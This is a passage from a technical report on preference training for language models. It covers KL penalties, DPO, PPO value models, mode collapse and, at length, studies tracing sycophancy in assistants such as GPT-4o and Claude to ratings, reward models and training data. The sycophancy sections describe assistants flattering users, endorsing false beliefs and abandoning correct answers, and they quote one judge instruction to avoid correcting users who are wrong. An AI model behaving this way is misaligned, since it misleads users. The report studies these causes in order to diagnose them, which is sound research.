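This can happen because DPO's loss depends on the ratio between two probabilities. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 5% to 0.01%, the loss decreases because the ratio rises from 2 to 100. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones no rater judged. More data may reduce this problem, but the example from Gopalan and colleagues shows that DPO can lower the true reward even with unlimited comparisons.

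To diagnose the cause of misbehavior, developers need a separate reward, or new human ratings, to define the target they meant to reach. The implicit reward alone isn't enough, because a trained model is always the exact target of its own implicit reward, so its distance from that target is zero however badly it behaves.

### One target, two nearest models

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the model is limited. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses and a choice between two models.

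| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | KL(model‖target) | KL(target‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.708 | 1.172 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.969 | 1.503 |

An algorithm that minimises KL(model‖target) selects model B, because model A puts 75% of its probability on a response that the target gives 5%. An algorithm that minimises KL(target‖model) selects model A, because model B puts only 5% on the response that the target gives 70%.

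Zhu and colleagues call KL(model‖target) the "forward" KL, but most papers on language models call it the "reverse" KL.

The RLHF objective corresponds to KL(model‖target), so choosing A lowers J by 0.739·β. B still isn't a good model, because it almost never gives the response that the target favours most. The direction of the KL divergence affects the optimum only when the model can't represent the target, since otherwise the target is the optimum in both directions. The direction can also affect which responses the model has learned when a run is unfinished.

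PPO minimises the first divergence, and supervised training on samples from the target minimises the second. If the two give different results with the same reward and β, both optimisers may still have worked perfectly, and the developers may need a larger model or one with more trainable parameters.

### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

Even when the model is large enough, the code for the KL penalty can change the target. The exact penalty is a sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimators. If q is a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model, they are

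K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q.

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which has two parts, because changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the model samples. The gradient includes only the second part if developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and only the first if they add it to the training loss.

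For K1, the first part of the gradient averages zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. Adding K1 to the loss gives no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, both placements give the wrong gradient.

| Estimator and placement | Average effect | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, but added noise | Unstable in many runs |
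| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A penalty on KL(base‖model) at each token | Stable, but with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

A short calculation suggests why K3 in the reward is so harmful. Suppose training has cut a token's probability to a tenth of its value under the base model. The penalty ought to push it back up. K1 is −2.3 for this token, so subtracting it raises the reward and encourages the model to use the token. K3 is 6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward and discourages the token further.

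K3 in the loss is a popular choice with the algorithm GRPO. It reverses the direction of the penalty, which changes the target. In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, treat each response as a single token and use the sound reward with β = 1. The usual target agrees with the user 6.2% of the time. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = π0(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one, and this optimum agrees 11.1% of the time. A developer who saw this difference between two programs might blame a poor optimiser, although each had reached the optimum of its own code.

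Shah and colleagues identified the faulty gradients using a tiny model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the correct gradient exactly. Only the gradient from putting K1 in the reward matched it on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using the same answer checker throughout and several values of β.

With β = 0.05, replacing K3 in the loss with K1 in the reward gave Qwen an average relative improvement of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college science questions. Llama's scores improved by 15.9% and 3.7%, respectively. The researchers didn't measure how close the models came to their targets. The two versions have different targets, so the higher scores may come partly from a better target, not only from better approximation.

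### When another copy or program writes the responses

These gradient calculations assume that the model in training wrote the responses it learns from. Large training runs often save time by having an older copy of the model write responses while the newest copy trains. Shah and colleagues tested delays of roughly 5, 10 and 20 training steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Training became unstable without a KL penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it, although no placement gives the correct gradient for whole responses when samples are delayed.

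A similar mismatch can arise without any delay. Developers often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two programs may round numbers differently, and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. If these differences are random and typically about 0.01 nats per token, they add up to about 1 nat over a 10,000-token response, which changes the response's probability by a factor of nearly three.

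To check for this, developers can have both programs compute the probabilities of the same responses with the same parameters, before any update. Any difference must come from the software or its settings. If the difference grows during a run as training becomes unstable, they can rerun that stretch with the training program generating the responses. This is slow, but it leaves the reward and β unchanged.

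### A value model that shortened the answers

PPO also uses a value model, another component that can fail, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. From these predictions, PPO calculates an "advantage" for each token, which estimates how much that token raises the expected reward. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which usually require long reasoning. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and the scores fell. A program assigned the reward by checking the final answer, so the reward did not obviously favour short responses. The researchers therefore suspected the optimisation. They plotted average advantage against token position and found that earlier tokens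 had systematically higher advantages.

The bias came from the common shortcut of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses. The copy gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the predicted reward rises as the text becomes more complete, even if the reasoning hasn't improved. A token's advantage is the sum of the later rises, with decreasing weights, and early tokens have more rises ahead of them. Training therefore favoured early tokens over later ones, and the responses got shorter.

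Yuan and colleagues corrected this by first training the value model on responses from the fixed starting model until it predicted their rewards well. They also found that the reward signal fades over long responses. PPO usually multiplies information from later tokens by a factor λ = 0.95 for each step back through the response. This also applies to the final reward when training the value model, so only 0.6% of the reward signal reaches a token 100 steps before the end, and practically none reaches one 1,000 steps before it. They set λ to 1 when training the value model, which removes the decay, and kept a smaller λ for the language model because it makes the updates less noisy.

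With both corrections, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0. The checker stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the original failure came from the algorithm. GRPO avoids this particular fault because it has no value model.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Changing the algorithm can also mislead developers when the reward makes learning slow for every algorithm they try. This can happen with the reward models that Razin and colleagues studied, which rank responses correctly but score the likely ones almost equally.

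The reason is easiest to see in a model with a separate parameter for each response. Ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient for a response y is

π(y)·(r(y) − E[r]).

The second factor is small for a likely response with a score close to the average, and the first is small for a rare response with an excellent score. Razin and colleagues also show that when the scores vary little, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

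In the earlier example where one response in 100,000 earns a reward of 2 and the rest earn nothing, the rare responses make up almost all of the target, but the variance of the reward under the base model is only 0.00004. If half of the base model's responses earned 2, the variance would be 1. All else equal, Razin and colleagues' cube-root bound on training time is about 29 times larger in the first case. Real training may be slower still, because it relies on samples. A batch of 1,000 responses will probably contain none of the rare ones, and the rewards are then all zero and don't show what to change.

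A larger learning rate can make up for reward scores that are all on a small scale, but it can't add responses that are missing from the batch. Reward variance also depends on the language model, since the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's typical responses and almost identical scores to another's.

When the base model's responses to a prompt all get similar rewards, PPO and GRPO may both leave the model almost unchanged, and developers who see the same fault after using each algorithm may wrongly blame the target. Before training, they can score a sample of the base model's responses to each prompt and calculate the variance of the rewards. If it is very low, they should also score good responses written by people or other models. If such a response has a reward high enough to outweigh its low probability under the base model, the target favours it, and a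 trained model that almost never produces it has approximated the target badly.

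## Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a useful case for these tests because researchers have studied it at every step from the ratings to the finished assistant. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to trace sycophancy through ratings, the reward model and training. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found four kinds of sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it (feedback sycophancy), shifted their answers toward the user's guess (answer sycophancy), and repeated the user's mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet (mimicry sycophancy). They also backed down when the user asked "Are you sure?", with Claude 1.3 wrongly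 admitting a mistake on 98% of questions.

### Ratings and reward scores

Sharma and colleagues studied what raters rewarded, using 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic published. They used GPT-4 to label which response in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness or agreement with the user. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

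Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness raised that chance too. The regression also can't show that raters rewarded sycophancy, because a response may match the user's beliefs when the user is right.

The researchers therefore collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each misconception, they had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored this reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply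 higher 45% of the time.

The 45% figure, from the comparison with explained corrections, is more informative. A bare correction gives no reasons, so the reward model may have preferred the sycophantic reply for its detail. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so some of the reward model's mistakes probably reflect rater errors.

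A further experiment separates the effect of the reward model from that of the model that writes the responses. The researchers drew 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model prompted to be sycophantic and compared which responses different scorers picked. An ideal scorer, which always prefers a truthful response, still ended up with a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model did so for about 75%.

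The ideal scorer fails only when the pool contains no truthful response, so for about a quarter of these misconceptions no reward model could have selected one. For about half, the pool contained a truthful response, but the Claude 2 reward model scored another response higher. These proportions don't apply to an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had asked the model to be sycophantic.

A "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model used the same network but added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This version picked truthful responses somewhat more often than the ordinary one, though much less often than the ideal scorer. The network could therefore detect some false responses that its ordinary score favoured. In those cases, the fault was in what the score rewarded, and a larger reward model might not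 have fixed it.

### Less sycophancy with best-of-n, more with reinforcement learning

Sharma and colleagues then optimised responses against the Claude 2 reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. But feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, so mimicry changed in opposite directions under the two methods. In a second reinforcement learning run, with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased and mimicry showed no clear trend.

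The comparison was not controlled, so these opposite results don't point to training as clearly as they normally would. The best-of-n responses came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, while reinforcement learning started from a different model. Best-of-n also selected from responses to the test prompts themselves, whereas reinforcement learning optimised responses to its training prompts and had to generalise to the test prompts. Finally, best-of-32 moves at most 2.5 nats from its base model, and training runs often move much further.

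The researchers argue that reinforcement learning would have removed sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. But this assumes that training would have succeeded, which is part of what an investigator is testing. The comparison with the non-sycophantic version of the reward model is better evidence that the reward model was at fault. With the same base model, prompts and n, the ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses.

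### When the target increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when a reward makes the target more sycophantic than the base model. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In this report's notation (their β is the inverse), the theorem is

P(agree under target) − P(agree under base model) = Cov(A(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z.

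The covariance is taken over the base model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average weight exp(r/β) than the others. The proof uses only the target formula. The target's agreement rate is the base model's average of A·exp(r/β) divided by Z, where Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the base model's agreement rate leaves the covariance divided by Z.

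If the base model agrees with probability p, the change equals

p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average weight of agreeing responses and m₀ that of all others. In the earlier example with the flawed reward, p = 0.3, m₁ = 2.718, m₀ = 2.473 and Z = 2.546, so agreement rises by 0.02, from 30% to 32%. That reward scores agreement no higher than correction. Agreement still rises, because the flawed reward gives evasion nothing and so pulls down the average weight of the alternatives. The factor p·(1 − p) also shows that the reward has little effect on prompts where the base model almost always agrees or almost never does, unless the weights differ greatly.

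The best-of-n version replaces the exponential weight with a power of u(y), the response's rank among the base model's responses:

P(agree under best-of-n) − P(agree under base model) = n·Cov(A(y), u(y)ⁿ⁻¹).

This holds exactly if no two responses tie. Both methods increase agreement when it is more common among the highest-scoring responses than among responses overall, though the two methods define "highest-scoring" differently.

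Because both covariances depend on the base model, the same reward can have opposite effects on two models. Suppose a reward model gives one point for polished writing, regardless of agreement. Two base models each agree with a false belief 40% of the time. The first writes 10% polished agreement, 30% careless agreement, 50% polished corrections and 10% careless corrections. With β = 1, its target agrees 28% of the time. The second writes 30% polished agreement, 10% careless agreement, 20% polished corrections and 40% careless corrections, and its target agrees 49% of the time. Such a difference between the starting models could explain why mimicry fell under best-of-n and rose during reinforcement learning, even if the algorithm worked correctly.

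When optimisation is weak (large β), the agreement rate changes by approximately Cov(A, r)/β, so it rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When optimisation is strong (small β), a few extreme scores can make it fall instead. Suppose the base model agrees half the time, agreement always scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The target agrees 60% of the time at β = 2, 52% at β = 1 and only 3% at β = 0.5. A developer who measured only the average scores would have predicted that agreement would keep rising as β fell.

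### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues also show that if raters follow the usual rule and the reward model learns their choices perfectly, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which raters choose agreement over correction. The kind of response that wins more often can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing responses have a slightly lower average reward.

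To test actual reward models, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed language models to write 64 responses supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar proportions for all three reward models.

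They then applied best-of-n sampling to a separate model. Larger values of n made the selected responses more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. Best-of-n changes no parameters, so the reward must have caused both shifts.

Tone may explain part of the 30–40% figure. The instruction to support the user probably made responses warmer and more assertive as well as more likely to agree, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling, but this experiment can't show that because no raters judged the same responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs offer some support for their conclusion, since people chose the agreeable version slightly more often than the reward models did.

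Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-n test because they used an existing public model, which may not have been trained on any of the three rewards they measured.

Because the theorem assumes that training reaches the target exactly, it shows that a wrong target alone can make a model more sycophantic. In practice, a faulty algorithm could add to the effect or hide it. The same mathematics gives a way to repair the target. Subtracting β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response, whenever that number is positive, returns agreement to the base model's rate and otherwise changes the target as little as possible. In the flawed example, the penalty is 0.09 points and agreement returns to 30%. The repair does not correct any excess agreement already present in the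 base model.

### How much do raters like agreement?

A study published by Meta researchers in October 2026 suggests that raters are less to blame for sycophancy than they seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) objects to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since an assistant ought to agree with a user who is right. The researchers built an automatic grader that first judges whether the user's claim deserves agreement and then how far the response agrees. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in about 92% of test cases.

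They applied it to three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed; Chatbot Arena, votes from people comparing models on a public website; and Community Alignment, choices by people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

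| Collection | Any agreement | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Most of the preference for agreement disappears if you count only inappropriate agreement. This fits the regression Sharma and colleagues ran on the same data. They found a modest preference for responses that match the user's beliefs, but they didn't separate true beliefs from false ones.

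These averages combine very different results, however. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, raters preferred agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment the preference was 2.3 points against agreement. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the misconception themselves. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters.

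A weak preference in the ratings can strongly affect the target. In HH-RLHF, when exactly one of two responses agreed inappropriately, raters preferred that response about 58% of the time. Under the usual rule, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.32 points. If agreeing always added that much reward and nothing else affected the reward, a base model that agreed 30% of the time would have a target that agrees 37% of the time with β = 1, and 91% with β = 0.1. These figures are not forecasts, because real rewards also depend on accuracy and many other qualities, which strong optimisation amplifies too. Estimating how much sycophancy a rating bias causes therefore requires knowing β and the competing rewards as well as the size of the bias.

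### Judges' instructions and users' profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment with AI judges, though not on the three collections, to see whether well-meant instructions can accidentally reward sycophancy. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but for social harmony the model instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

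They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against each set with GRPO. Models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The rate was higher with the emphasised value for all 20 values. Since only the judge's instructions changed within each pair, this is direct evidence that the reward caused the difference.

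The 2.95-point difference is not an estimate of how much sycophancy such instructions cause in practice, because the researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect. Of 20 values picked at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The emphasised values added only about two points compared with a neutral judge. But the difference was still growing when training ended, from 1.66 points after 500 steps to 2.95 after 1,000, so the targets themselves may differ by more.

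The study's largest effect on finished models came from adding a paragraph about the user, with no further training. The researchers gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into agreement, with and without this profile. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from an average of about 22%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, which suggests that the models were adapting to the person described. The profiles and messages were synthetic and made the users' views unusually obvious, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

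We can't tell from this result whether the target or the training is at fault. Adding a profile changes the prompt, and each prompt has its own target. The reward models used to train these assistants may favour responses that suit the profile, or training may have included too few profiles for the assistants to learn when to ignore them. Developers could find out by using their own reward model to score responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user, with and without the profile.

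### Sycophancy before feedback training

The base model also helps determine the target, and it may be sycophantic before training uses any rater's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models for sycophancy at each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. A test by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their framing of a problem. In the table, "After examples" means the model trained on example responses, which is the base model π0 for feedback training. All figures are percentages.

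| Test | Model | After pretraining | After examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
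| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases in social sycophancy came from the example responses, which developers select. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

That is a fair conclusion about where these models first became sycophantic, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the preference data. A good reward would have removed much of the sycophancy, as the sound reward in the earlier example cuts agreement from 30% to 6%. If a model agrees with 92% of users' opinions both before and after preference training, either the reward failed to discourage agreement or training failed to follow the reward, and we can't tell which from the table.

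Other researchers place the origin elsewhere, partly because they measure different things. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. When the prompt included a person's claim about the answer, every pretrained model shifted toward that claim, and shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected to them without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave up its answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from.

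Yao and colleagues also point out a flaw in measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than the lead its original answer had. If a model's log-odds favour the right answer by 2 and the claim shifts them by 3, the model switches. If training raises the lead to 4, the model keeps its answer, although the claim still shifts the log-odds by 3. A test that counts only changed answers would register this as a drop in sycophancy.

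This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because pretrained models abandoned many correct answers on SycEval. But SycEval's challenges escalate from a simple objection to arguments and citations, which a pretrained model may treat as evidence.

### Sycophancy from comparisons that look neutral

The audits of human ratings rely on a harmful preference being visible in the comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it wasn't. The researchers asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training with DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

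Yet the preferred responses in the DPO data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant accepting a false correction.

The sycophancy apparently came from the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO fits a reward that explains why one response was preferred over the other, and in these pairs, sounding like the large model explains it well. A model that learns to resemble the large model in general may also learn to give in when challenged, even though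 no training example shows this.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. Models trained on this half of the data gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time when the tiny model's responses were the preferred ones. They also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results.

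The swap changed only the labels, so the comparisons must have caused the difference. Results from other algorithms partly support this. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. Training only on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the increase depends partly on the contrast with the rejected ones.

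Whether this makes the target wrong depends on what reward the comparisons imply for conversations they hardly cover. Researchers could find out by fitting an ordinary reward model to the same pairs and running the best-of-n test on the challenges.

The sycophancy remained even after the researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to the change in behaviour. They recommend choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy to write the paired responses. For Tülu 3, an AI judge chose among responses from many models, and DPO on those choices slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

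### How much each cause could explain

The contribution of preference training to sycophancy varies between tests. In Blank and colleagues' test, it accounts for 20 of OLMo 3's 32 points. In Yang and colleagues' test of social sycophancy, it accounts for only 4 of OLMo 3's 88 points, and most of the rest was present after pretraining or came from the example responses. Developers who want an assistant to stand by correct answers should therefore look first at the comparisons used in preference training, while those whose assistant validates users too readily should start with the example responses.

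The Meta figures can't be added up into shares either, because the 10.6 points describe raters' choices, the 2.95 points compare two deliberately opposed sets of instructions, and the 6.97 points measure the effect of changing the prompt.

The evidence that sycophancy comes from the target is much stronger than the evidence that it comes from the training algorithm. Changing the reward model's prompt, the judge's instructions or the labels changed sycophancy while the optimisation method stayed the same. The best evidence of a training fault is that mimicry rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but differences between the starting models and prompts could explain that rise. None of these studies compared a trained model with best-of-n responses from its own starting model at the same average reward, so the algorithm could be responsible for none of the sycophancy or a substantial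 part of it.

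## Where the loss of variety comes from

Models trained on feedback tend to give fewer distinct answers than the models they started from, a fault researchers call mode collapse. Most of the evidence suggests that sycophancy comes from the target, but different researchers have blamed the loss of variety on the raters, the target, the divergence that training minimises or the path that training takes.

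### Fewer solutions, and sometimes fewer successes

Variety is easiest to measure on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such problems. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and no reward model is needed. Their program also records which solution an answer uses. They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

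V = 1 − Σ q(c)²,

where q(c) is the share of the correct answers that use solution c. Getting more answers right doesn't raise V by itself.

Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of problem lowered V in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the algorithm. Commercial models' answers varied even less. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured 128 networks eight times each without a mistake, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per network on average. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which stage of training caused this.

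Concentration can also make a model lose correct answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using GRPO without a KL penalty. On one test, the accuracy of the model's most likely answer rose from 42.4% to 58.5%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 75.0% to 67.7%.

The target can't explain that fall. With a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty, the target multiplies the base model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), then divides all the probabilities by Z. The target is therefore at least as likely as the base model to get any question right, whether in one attempt or 16. Without a penalty, many distributions are optimal, but all of them are always right. A model that solves fewer problems than its base model in 16 attempts hasn't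 reached any optimum on those problems, perhaps because it learned from other ones. It is less obvious whether the target keeps the variety among correct answers.

### Does the target contain any variety?

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that without a KL penalty, if one response scores highest, the optimum gives it all the probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even with the penalty, the usual settings define a target with little variety. Their argument is based on the ratio between two responses' probabilities under the target, which equals the base model's ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β).

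Suppose the base model gives two responses the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target makes that response e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so a small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the score differences between good responses are mostly noise.

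Raising β doesn't make good responses equally likely either. In one of their examples, the first response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The target gives them equal probability only at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value, the target favours the first response because it is more likely under the base model. Below it, the target favours the second because its reward is higher. The β that balances the two would be different for another pair of responses.

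With right-or-wrong rewards, however, any two correct answers have the same reward, so the exponent is zero and the target keeps the base model's ratio between them at every β. If the base model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a lack of variety, because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability.

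They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the standard runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The target can explain at least part of the tendency towards 1, but any run that settled on 2 missed its target, because the target never gives a higher probability to the answer the base model found less likely when both earn the same reward.

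The researchers then changed the reward. For each response y that was good enough, they replaced the reward with

r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(y)),

where z is the good response that the base model finds most likely. In the target formula, this cancels π0(y), so every good response gets the same probability. With the new reward, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The algorithm can therefore maintain variety when the target asks for an even split, though this doesn't show how much of the original collapse came from the original target.

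The results were weaker on open-ended chat prompts, where Qwen3-1.7B was trained against a reward model. With the same algorithm, the modified reward raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 to between 4.14 and 4.62, with margins of about 0.25. A measure of differences in meaning barely changed and stayed below the untrained model's level.

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the objective, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". That is fair for finely graded scores with a small β, but too strong for right-or-wrong rewards, where the target is as varied as the base model's correct answers.

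### A varied target that a limited model misses

Dymetman studied right-or-wrong rewards and viewed the target more favourably. As β shrinks, the target approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct answers. Of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the base model, measured by the KL penalty.

The target gets close to the filtered model before β is very small. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the target is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Reducing β further hardly changes the target, so if variety keeps falling, the cause must be in training.

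Dymetman uses an example to explain how this can happen. There are five possible responses, A to E, of which A, B and C are correct. He compares four distributions a model might produce. The last two columns give the training objective J, calculated from his probabilities.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E | Correct | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
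| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Spread out | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Single answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest J of the four at both values of β. If the network can represent only the other three, which of them is best depends on β. The spread-out distribution is best at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it is the worst of the three and the single answer is best.

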